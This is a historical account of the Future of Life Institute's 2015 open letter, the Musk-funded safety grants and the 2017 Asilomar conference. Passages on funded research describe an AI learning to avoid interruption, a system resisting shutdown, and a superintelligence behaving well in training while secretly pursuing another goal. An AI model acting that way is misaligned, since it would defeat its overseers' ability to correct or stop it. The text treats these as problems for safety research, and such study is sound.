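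These later totals are a poor measure of expert opinion. The newsletter noted that anyone could sign online, and AI Magazine reported that the signatories described themselves as students, artists, film-makers and health workers as well as computer scientists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), FLI confirms every signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a person review each signature. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to their public declaration. These checks help to establish that a signatory is real, but not that the signatory is an AI researcher. The first hundred or so names are much better evidence of opinion in the field.

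### How the press reported it

Many readers learned of the letter from headlines that had little to do with it. CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong because the signatories had pledged nothing and had asked for more research. Live Science ran a similar headline, *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*.

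The articles were often more accurate than their headlines. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* explained that the signatories were not calling for a ban, though it credited them with a call for "responsible oversight" that is not in the letter. The Register noted that the letter's tone was much more cheerful than Hawking's and Musk's own warnings. Those warnings contributed to the misleading coverage, because reporters used them to fill out a story that was otherwise about research topics. The BBC, for example, followed its summary of the letter with Hawking's remark about the end of the human race.

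Most headlines about killer robots were about other events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* covered Musk's gift, announced four days after the letter was released. In July 2015 the same newspaper published *Musk, Hawking: Terminate killer robots before they terminate us*, about a separate FLI letter that, unlike the first, called for a ban on some autonomous weapons. Musk and Hawking signed both letters, so the two are easy to confuse.

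The misreporting dismayed some of the people behind the January letter. Krakovna told Popular Science that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Selman said one purpose had been to calm public fear of superintelligence and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's private data. He thought runaway AI was a subject for "a few people" to try to define. The magazine called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". When Musk's gift became public, it added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

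### Was the wording too mild?

Signing such a mild letter may not have meant much. The signatories did not share a view of the danger. An early signatory wrote in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that AI capable of threatening society was probably some way off, and that researchers had spent the past 30 or 40 years predicting it was 30 or 40 years away.

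In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), the second and third people on the list, shared Selman's objection that computational complexity stood in the way of an intelligence explosion. They urged their colleagues to focus on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. But they also wanted research on how people might lose control of AI, even if the risks were "very small and far in the future".

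Another article by the same two authors started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about superintelligence, in a thread now titled *misleading title removed*. One participant complained that the pair had placed doomsday scenarios in "the realm of science fiction", and that no mainstream academic was working on how to control a superintelligence. Another replied that Dietterich had just attended a workshop where Soares presented one of MIRI's open problems, and that it was now "more effective to treat AI safety issues as mainstream than fringe".

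The second participant had a good case about researchers. AI Magazine printed the research-priorities paper as well as the letter, which brought corrigibility and the containment of dangerous systems to the attention of the wider profession. The paper cites at least six of MIRI's technical reports alongside ordinary work on software verification. Dietterich and Horvitz published their call for "deeper study" of superintelligence in the magazine of the main American computing society. Both would probably have withheld their support if they had first had to accept Bostrom's forecasts.

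The letter was mild enough that it could appeal to people who did not see AI as a threat to humanity. A University of Georgia institute, which thought the letter "rather modest", polled its students, staff and alumni and reported a little over 70 replies in the university's newsletter. Of the 11 current and former faculty members who answered, nine said that AI would never threaten human existence, yet seven thought research into reducing its negative effects worthwhile. The sample is tiny and unscientific, but at least five of the 11 must have held both views.

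Even this wording was too strong for the head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think-tank, who in December 2015 accused the promoters of such research of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that their aim was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They argued that an accident on the scale of the stock-market flash crash could damage public confidence and hold the field back. The absence of any limit on development was deliberate, since two of the people most responsible for the letter publicly defended it on the ground that it would help AI research continue.

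That defence makes the criticism that the letter was too mild much more serious when applied to the company leaders who signed it. An academic who had thought the subject disreputable risked some standing by signing. But Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had talked about safety for years, and signing did not commit them to anything that would slow DeepMind down. Their signatures are good evidence that they thought safety research worthwhile in 2015, but very little evidence of what they would do if such research conflicted with their company's progress.

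FLI later proposed a measure that would restrict AI companies' work. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, about twelve times the number who signed the 2015 letter. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman and Suleyman were not among them. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going".

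## Musk's $10 million and the research it paid for

Soon after AI researchers signed the open letter, Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million on 15 January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them.

CSER (2015) announced the same day that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk attached no conditions that affected AI companies.

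### The call for proposals

According to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), the Future of Life Institute opened a grant competition on 22 January, with short proposals due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May. It announced the winners on 1 July, just over five months after the competition opened.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years. FLI also offered larger grants, of up to about $1.5 million, to set up an AI policy research centre. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

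The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would not pay for research meant only to make AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable, and it preferred projects that ordinary funders would turn down as too speculative or too long-term. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* warned applicants against "fishing for money", which meant redescribing an existing research programme to fit the theme. FLI said it would reject such proposals and would not renew any it had funded by mistake.

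Nearly 300 teams applied. Together they asked for $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and FLI had planned to award about $6 million.

### Three equal instalments

The best account of the competition comes from its second donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy said that Musk's contribution to this first round was capped at $6 million, which FLI had to pay out at $2 million a year for three years.

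The even split made short projects hard to fund. Suppose the reviewers chose projects needing $2 million in the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects. The remaining projects would need $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $500,000 unused each year. FLI could not bring that money forward to fund more projects in the first year, so it would spend only $5 million of the $6 million while turning away good applicants. It could use the whole sum only if every project ran for three years and cost the same each year.

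Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely from the start. It regarded this as the first set of grants aimed at bringing mainstream academics into AI safety, and it worried that rejecting good applicants would discourage them from working on the subject. After the first round of reviews, it concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. In May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and eventually gave $1,186,000. FLI could use this money for short projects without running into the yearly limit.

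Howie Lempel, who managed the grant for Open Philanthropy, also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the yearly limit, in some cases spreading one or two years' funding over three. But in a follow-up a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy noted that FLI still had to issue its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan their work and hire people.

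### Amodei's part in the selection

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, missed the San Juan conference but helped decide who received the money that followed it. He assessed the first-round applications with Lempel and then joined FLI's review panel.

Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Of these, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or dropped out. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the 10 would have reached the second round without him. If so, four of the 37 winning projects owed their grants partly to Amodei. Open Philanthropy did not name these projects, so readers cannot use them to tell what kind of safety research he favoured in 2015.

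Lempel and Daniel Dewey both thought that Amodei's presence had probably helped. Neither was really independent. Dewey, a co-author of the research-priorities paper, had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff also reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's accounts before publication, which makes the criticisms in them more persuasive than the praise.

One criticism was that FLI told the finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although it had advertised that figure as roughly the bottom of the range. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they had considered withdrawing because a full proposal was a lot of work for such a small grant. They stayed in, but some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds.

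Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks. Fuxin Li, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642 to study how to tell when such a network is about to be wrong. Li pointed out in the proposal that a network could misread an image after changes too slight for a person to see.

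The gap mattered because frontier companies later built their most capable systems with deep learning. Not everyone expected this in 2015. Owen Cotton-Barratt's team at Oxford, which won a grant to study how to set priorities in safety research, wrote that it did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the time.

### How far the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, an average of about $63,000 per team per year over three years. The exact total is uncertain. FLI's 2015 report put it at $7.1 million, but the individual grants listed there add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's current web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

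Most teams received much less than the average. Nick Bostrom received a single grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that this would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The other 36 grants averaged about $145,000, or $48,000 a year over three years. The median grant was $125,000, or less than $42,000 a year.

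Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. It put their average budget at about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a graduate student to cost. One of the smaller grants gave $49,310 to AI Impacts, which researches when human-level AI might arrive. That was enough to keep a part-time researcher for about a year (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

At least nine of the grants, worth 42 per cent of the total, went to people who had attended the San Juan conference. The two largest project grants went to Stuart Russell ($342,727) and Francesca Rossi ($275,000), both members of FLI's scientific advisory board. This does not show favouritism, since they were among the best-qualified applicants and FLI used outside experts as reviewers. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality,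 without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. But the reviews were confidential, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

FLI also funded researchers who did not share Bostrom's fears. Thomas Dietterich, who had mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion, received $200,000. Bart Selman, whose doubts about runaway progress were based on computational complexity, received $24,950 to study what it implies for scaling up AI.

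### What some of the researchers did

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the projects as the researchers proposed them, and the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) groups publications by the grant it credits for them.

**Owain Evans**, at Oxford, received $227,212 to improve inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's wishes from their behaviour. The usual algorithms assumed that people always choose the best way of getting what they want. Suppose that a student keeps putting off an essay. An algorithm that makes this assumption will conclude that the student does not much care about finishing it. Evans proposed to build procrastination, impulsiveness and mistaken beliefs into the algorithm's model of the person. In outline, the system considers many possible sets of preferences and asks how likely someone with those preferences,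 and with ordinary human weaknesses, would be to act as the student did:

P(preferences | actions) ∝ P(actions | preferences, weaknesses) × P(preferences)

The method depends heavily on which weaknesses it assumes people have. A student who cares about the essay but procrastinates can behave exactly like one who does not care, so the system cannot distinguish the two by observing only the delay. Evans therefore planned to compare the algorithms' conclusions with people's own judgements about their preferences.

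FLI credits the grant with two 2015 papers by Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. The grant began only in September of that year, so the team had probably started the work already, and it is unclear how much of it depended on Musk's money.

**Benja Fallenstein**, at MIRI, received $250,000 for more abstract work. The proposal compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 derivation of the ideal rocket equation, decades before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. MIRI wanted similar foundations for AI alignment, including a better toy model of a corrigible system, meaning one that accepts correction.

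The best-known result was a 2016 paper on "logical induction" by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. They developed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and improves these estimates as it keeps calculating. This is relevant to recursive self-improvement because an AI system designing a more capable successor could not work out everything the successor would do, and would need a sound way to reason about calculations it had not finished. The paper is theoretical and does not give engineers a method for making a particular system safe.

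FLI also funded a rival approach, giving $196,650 to **Bas Steunebrink** at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. Steunebrink argued that mathematical proofs were the wrong tool for self-improving systems, partly because of the logical obstacle described in the research-priorities paper. Steunebrink proposed systems that change themselves in very small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports. This avoids the logical problem but gives a weaker guarantee, because a change can pass every test so far and still fail in a new situation. It made sense to fund both approaches because so little was known about how such systems would work.

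**Paul Christiano**, then at Berkeley, received only $50,000. He started from the problem that having a person approve every decision makes a system safer but slow and expensive, while a system that pursues a goal alone can be dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed a system that would do what its human operator would have done if involved. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might not understand a complex task well enough to give useful guidance even when asked.

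Dietterich's project dealt with what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers had not anticipated. A standard system chooses the action with the highest expected value, given the possibilities it knows about. Dietterich wanted the system to detect when its surroundings no longer matched its model, rule out unsafe actions, and then choose the best of the rest. If it was too unsure, it would ask a person for help.

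FLI lists *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, under Bostrom's grant and notes that Google DeepMind co-authored it. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped by its operator if interruptions tend to reduce its reward. Armstrong and Orseau described a way to make the learning process ignore interruptions, so that the system has no incentive to prevent them. The paper addresses part of the control problem for systems that learn from rewards, which DeepMind was building at the time.

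Other papers had a looser connection to safety. FLI lists a paper by Aijun Bai and Russell under Russell's value alignment grant. It is about grouping similar situations together so that a planning program can look further ahead, which mainly makes the program more capable. The paper does not represent the whole project, since Russell also worked on learning human values, but it shows how hard it was for FLI to keep safety research separate from ordinary AI research. In its follow-up, Open Philanthropy said it had become more worried about projects that were nominally about safety but mostly continued what the researchers would have done anyway. It did not name the projects.

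### How much of the pledge reached researchers

In July 2015 FLI said it would keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It used half of this three years later. Conn's (2018) *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* announced grants to ten teams and confirmed that both rounds came from the original $10 million. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* linked the second round to the goals of the Asilomar Principles, one of which calls for funding such research.

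The second round was narrower and focused on AGI. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for research on governing AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to a safety agreement. The figures for applications come from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
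| Teams applying | Nearly 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Teams funded | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded | About $7 million | $2 million |
| Musk's share | At most $6 million | $2 million |

Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution, the first round used between $5.3 million and $5.9 million of Musk's money, depending on which of FLI's totals is right. The two rounds together therefore account for between $7.3 million and $7.9 million of his $10 million pledge, leaving more than $2 million unexplained.

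FLI's tax filings do not show whether Musk paid the full $10 million. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in a database of American non-profits, gives yearly totals but no donors' names. From 2015 to 2018, FLI recorded $10.4 million in contributions from all donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was $1.2 million, and Jaan Tallinn and others also gave money. If Musk had paid the full amount by the end of 2018, some of it must have bypassed FLI's accounts.

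FLI arranged to make the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a charity holds the money and pays it out, and an adviser, in this case FLI, recommends the recipients. Money paid directly from the fund to a university might never appear in FLI's filings. That could explain why FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015 while its tax filing for the year shows expenses of only $1.7 million.

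Two other reports can mislead. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* says that Musk's foundation gave FLI $10 million in 2015, but FLI recorded only $2.1 million from all donors that year. The claim could be true only if most of the money went into the donor-advised fund. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported that the foundation gave FLI $4 million. FLI held back the same amount in 2015, but Fortune did not connect the gift to the pledge, and FLI had already awarded half of the reserve by 2018. FLI is also unlikely to have run a third round of $2 million soon afterwards, unless the fund paid for it directly, because FLI's total expenses for 2019 and 2020 combined were about $1.7 million.

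At least $7.3 million of Musk's pledge seems to have gone into announced grants, but whether he paid the rest is unknown. Musk had meanwhile become a funder of OpenAI, and his relationship with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) later changed. FLI's *Finances* states that the institute no longer accepts donations from companies trying to build AGI, and gives Musk's SpaceXAI as an example.

### A small programme in a new field

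By the end of 2016, FLI had credited the first round with 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the winners had organised or attended 87 workshops. These numbers show that the researchers were active, but not whether they had made AI safer or what would have happened without the money.

Open Philanthropy tried to answer that last question, though it admitted it had not studied the projects in depth. Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and they would probably have done similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead without the competition. On these estimates, it made a clear difference to perhaps a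 third of the projects.

The indirect effects may have been larger. The grants supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt organised at a major machine-learning conference in 2016, which presented safety to researchers who might never have gone to a meeting on the subject. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main funders of American computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 letter. He then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. The NSF has far more money than FLI had, so even a small change in its calls can matter more than another grant. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether FLI's grant competition, as distinct from the letter, contributed to the NSF's decision to contact Russell.

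The competition also showed that many academics would work on the subject if someone paid them. Applicants asked for about 15 times as much as FLI could award. Some no doubt applied mainly for the money, and Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led it to expect, but it still thought there were more good proposals than Musk's $6 million could support.

The programme was small by FLI's later standards. In 2025 the institute gave $26.7 million to other charitable organisations, about 12 times the average yearly value of the 2015 grants. FLI does not break that figure down by subject, so only part of it may have gone to AI safety research.

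## The Asilomar conference of January 2017

FLI held its second conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a seaside conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Scientists knew the place because geneticists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering DNA and agreed to avoid some kinds of experiment.

### Two years of change

In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco. Altman and Musk became its co-chairs, and Sutskever left Google to be its research director. Amodei joined in 2016. DeepMind now had a rival with a similar ambition, and some signatories of the 2015 letter were competing with each other.

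DeepMind had also produced the most famous AI result of the period. On 27 January 2016 it announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Go is a board game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, and the New York Times reported that even top researchers had expected this to take another decade. Two weeks before the announcement, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had said that such a program probably did not exist, although AlphaGo had already won the match. A few months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous ten years.

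Go players rely heavily on intuition, because nobody can calculate far enough ahead. The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI came to believe that AlphaGo's way of teaching itself was a path to superintelligence. This was a large extrapolation from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but both laboratories based their research on it.

### Organisers and guests

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants, about twice as many as in San Juan, but it omits Hassabis, who gave a talk. All seven future company leaders attended.

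Google no longer dominated the guest list as it had in 2015. At least eight participants worked for OpenAI or helped to run it. LeCun came from Facebook, Andrew Ng from Baidu, Kate Crawford from Microsoft, Guru Banavar from IBM and Tom Gruber from Apple. Google's most senior people also came, including its co-founder Larry Page and former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Page and Sutskever are listed as participants but had no speaking slots.

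Several less prominent guests later had a large influence on the frontier companies. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board, and in 2023 they, Sutskever and a fourth director briefly removed Altman as chief executive.

Some safety advocates had meanwhile taken jobs at the laboratories. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, worked at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who had won an FLI grant while at Berkeley, was at OpenAI. Their moves gave the laboratories more expertise in value alignment but left fewer outside specialists to judge the companies.

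None of DeepMind's founders sat on the scientific organising committee, although all three had done so in 2015. FLI did not explain the change. Large technology companies were still represented, as the committee's seven members included Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Musk was one of five sponsors, along with Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project, the investor Alexander Tamas and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, a research centre at MIT. When he helped fund this conference on AI safety, he was also co-chairing one of the laboratories whose work attendees discussed.

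### The grantees' workshop

Before the main conference, FLI held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients on 4 and 5 January. Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Owain Evans spoke in the session on how machines could learn human values. Other sessions covered verification, self-modifying systems, uncertainty, governance and education.

The organisers also scheduled panels to debate the assumptions behind the research. One panel discussed whether people would ever build human-level AI. Another, titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", brought together Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had argued that runaway progress might never happen, and several grant winners, including Bart Selman, Bas Steunebrink and Katja Grace, who studied AI forecasts.

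Amodei, who had helped choose the grant winners in 2015, gave a short talk at Asilomar. He also joined Eliezer Yudkowsky, nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and two machine-learning researchers on a "red-team" panel, which looked for ways AGI could go wrong.

### The main programme

The conference proper opened with a reception on Thursday evening and followed much the same order as in San Juan, from economics to human-level AI, superintelligence and law. On Friday, Suleyman and Ng discussed how AI was automating work. Schmidt sat on a second economics panel with the economist Jeffrey Sachs and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman closed the day with a conversation about what makes people happy, a question that matters if automation leaves many people without work.

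Hassabis, LeCun and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked at Google, gave talks on Saturday morning about creating human-level AI. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel that included Oren Etzioni, a critic of the 2014 warnings who had not attended the San Juan conference. LeCun was one of the Facebook researchers who had tried to talk Musk out of his fears at a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's home in November 2014.

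The afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Legg, Nick Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks, and then Musk and Hassabis joined seven others for the best-known panel of the conference. On a later panel, Amodei of OpenAI, Legg and Krakovna of DeepMind, and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed what technical research could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. MIRI was one of the groups that had worried about AGI longest.

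On Sunday, Altman spoke on a panel about AI and law with Crawford, two legal scholars and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. Another panel that morning, on policy and governance, included Jason Matheny, who ran the research agency of the American intelligence services, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons.

FLI again applied a confidentiality rule, which it called the "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It published talks only with the speaker's approval, which most speakers gave. It also filmed the main panels. Legg's talk is one of the few without slides or a video of its own.

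### The superintelligence panel

Max Tegmark chaired the nine-person panel. The members, besides Musk and Hassabis, were Bostrom, Kurzweil, Russell, Selman, Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers and the author Sam Harris.

Tegmark began with quick questions about whether superintelligence was possible and whether it would happen. Everyone thought it was possible. Musk jokingly said "No", and the audience laughed. The New York Times placed the joke after the first question, but Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* placed it after the second. Bostrom said superintelligence would "probably" happen, and Harris said only a catastrophe or other world-changing event would prevent it.

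Musk made a similar point later, when he said people were headed for either "superintelligence or civilization ending". Big Think reported that he then asked what kind of world with superintelligence people would like to live in. He apparently meant that AI would keep advancing unless civilisation collapsed first, so people should decide what they wanted from it. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for a prediction that superintelligence might destroy the world.

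The panellists disagreed about how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. Musk thought that once AI matched the most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity combined. Several others expected it to take years. Selman questioned whether AI would reach human level at a single moment. The Marketing AI Institute reported that he expected AI to pass human ability in some areas well before others, because AI is a collection of technologies that develop at different speeds.

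These estimates were about how long a takeoff would last, not when it would begin. The Trustless Computing Association's blog post *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* claimed that everyone on the panel thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away, but none of the remarks it quoted support this. In a 2018 interview with The New York Times, Hassabis still spoke of preparing for "the decades to come". He also called Musk's views extreme and Zuckerberg's extreme in the other direction.

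Harris argued that anyone who takes comfort in AGI being 50 or 100 years away is assuming that this is long enough to learn how to build it safely, but nobody knows how long that will take. Kurzweil doubted that people would agree on when AGI had arrived. People had stopped counting chess and Go as real AI once machines mastered them, and he expected the argument over AGI to last until it had been around for several years.

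### Slowing down and coordinating

The panel spent part of the discussion on whether developers could slow down near the end. *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" as one of the recording's topics.

The fullest written version of what Hassabis said is the Trustless Computing Association's transcription. It is rough (the economist Erik Brynjolfsson appears as "Eric Rinolson"), so the exact wording is unreliable, but the main points are clear. Hassabis thought it would be good if the most capable developers agreed on safety procedures, such as taking three years to verify their systems. Asked about the main challenge, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid a harmful race at the end in which developers cut safety work because it did not make their systems more capable and might hold them back. He expected coordination to be especially hard between governments,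 and said people had not thought enough about how many advanced AI systems there should be or who should set their goals.

Bostrom was less hopeful about slowing everyone down, because too many powerful interests were pushing AI forward. He thought it might be easier to make sure whoever was in front had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition to superintelligence.

If the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend up to six months on safety tests without losing first place, but a three-year check would let the rival overtake it. A pause as long as the one Hassabis described would therefore need an agreement between competitors. Bostrom's proposal does not need one, but it gives every developer that hopes to be the responsible leader a reason to go faster now. Bostrom acknowledged that the advantages of arriving first made a slow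 transition hard to imagine unless only one developer was in a position to succeed.

Musk wanted almost the opposite distribution of power. He said a good future would need "democratization of AI", meaning that anyone who wanted AI's powers could have them. Otherwise, a small group with exclusive access could become dictators. He said people would also need a fast connection between their brains and computers to keep up with machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million in backing, to develop such a connection.

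Musk's position addresses the danger of concentrated power better than Bostrom's does. But if many groups can build superintelligence, none has a secure lead, and any agreement to slow down has to include all of them. Brynjolfsson asked from the audience whether AI might become concentrated anyway, with the leader pulling further ahead. If so, developers could not rely on competition to keep power widely spread.

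One panellist also called for government regulation. The transcription does not name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Musk, who said he dealt with regulators all the time in the aircraft and car industries. He did not much like them, but he thought AI was a public risk and should be regulated too.

Hassabis and Musk both publicly supported some restraint on AI development, though neither said that his own laboratory would slow down if others did not. Hassabis returned to the idea in 2026, proposing an American standards body and a possible coordinated slowdown by frontier companies, according to Semafor.

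### Scott Alexander's account

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, is the most detailed independent description of the conference. Conference policy discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so Alexander mostly described opinions without naming who held them. Readers therefore cannot tell which of these views came from the company leaders. Alexander was also a self-described outsider who had never programmed anything complicated, so his account is more reliable on the mood than on the technical arguments.

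Alexander described the conference as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on the subject. It included the story of a young researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, only to find that the professor was secretly working on it too. Alexander thought the organisers had made it easier for such people to attend by surrounding an afternoon on superintelligence with respectable topics such as jobs and biased algorithms.

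The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they had felt "a palpable sense of shared mission". Alexander was more sceptical. He thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone else valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Etzioni's remarks at another conference, in March 2018, support Alexander's view. Etzioni said that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

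Alexander found most of the economists convinced that machines were already putting people out of work. Some cited a recent study by Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that each additional industrial robot in the United States reduced employment by about seven workers. One economist used the history of horses to explain why earlier technology might be a poor guide to the future. Stirrups and railways increased the number of horses by making them more useful or creating more work for them, but cars replaced them. Many participants hoped to retrain unemployed lorry drivers as programmers. Alexander doubted this would work for everyone, since by his figures 30 to 50 per cent of American pupils failed algebra at secondary school.

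The technical discussions included a possible answer to Bostrom's worry that a capable system would resist shutdown. Researchers proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a system thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 2 units. If it first lets a person who knows which case is true switch it off when the plan is harmful, the expected benefit rises to 6 units, so the system has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

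This works only while the system believes the person knows better. A system confident in a mistaken idea of human values would have little reason to accept correction. Alexander reported that the technical participants thought the approach was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

Many participants worried that people could not tell why a neural network had made a decision. A prisoner denied parole because of a network's prediction might never learn the reason, even if its predictions were usually accurate. DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain AlphaGo's moves to the company's programmers. The problem would be worse with a superintelligent system, because it could behave well during training while pursuing some other goal, and nobody could check by inspecting its network.

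Alexander also heard political scientists and lawyers describe the race that Hassabis feared. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the winner gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip safety tests. Regulation might prevent this within a country, but preventing it between countries would take cooperation. Most participants were American or European, and they realised they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked any such researchers reading his blog to get in touch.

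Participants argued most openly over the draft principles, which they discussed in small groups at lunch. Alexander thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and enjoyed watching brilliant people debate them. His own table had a calm discussion led by a philosopher, but he heard that people at other tables had "done everything short of come to blows".

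## How the 23 principles were written and what they say

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the principles before attendees debated them over lunch at Asilomar. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and revised the drafts heavily before the conference.

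Stanford University, the White House and the IEEE, a large engineering association, had already published recommendations. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, liked that FLI had built on such work. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he compared the principles to a "meta-analysis", a study that combines the findings of earlier studies, and gave this as his reason for signing. The comparison is a little generous, since FLI described no method for weighing one report against another.

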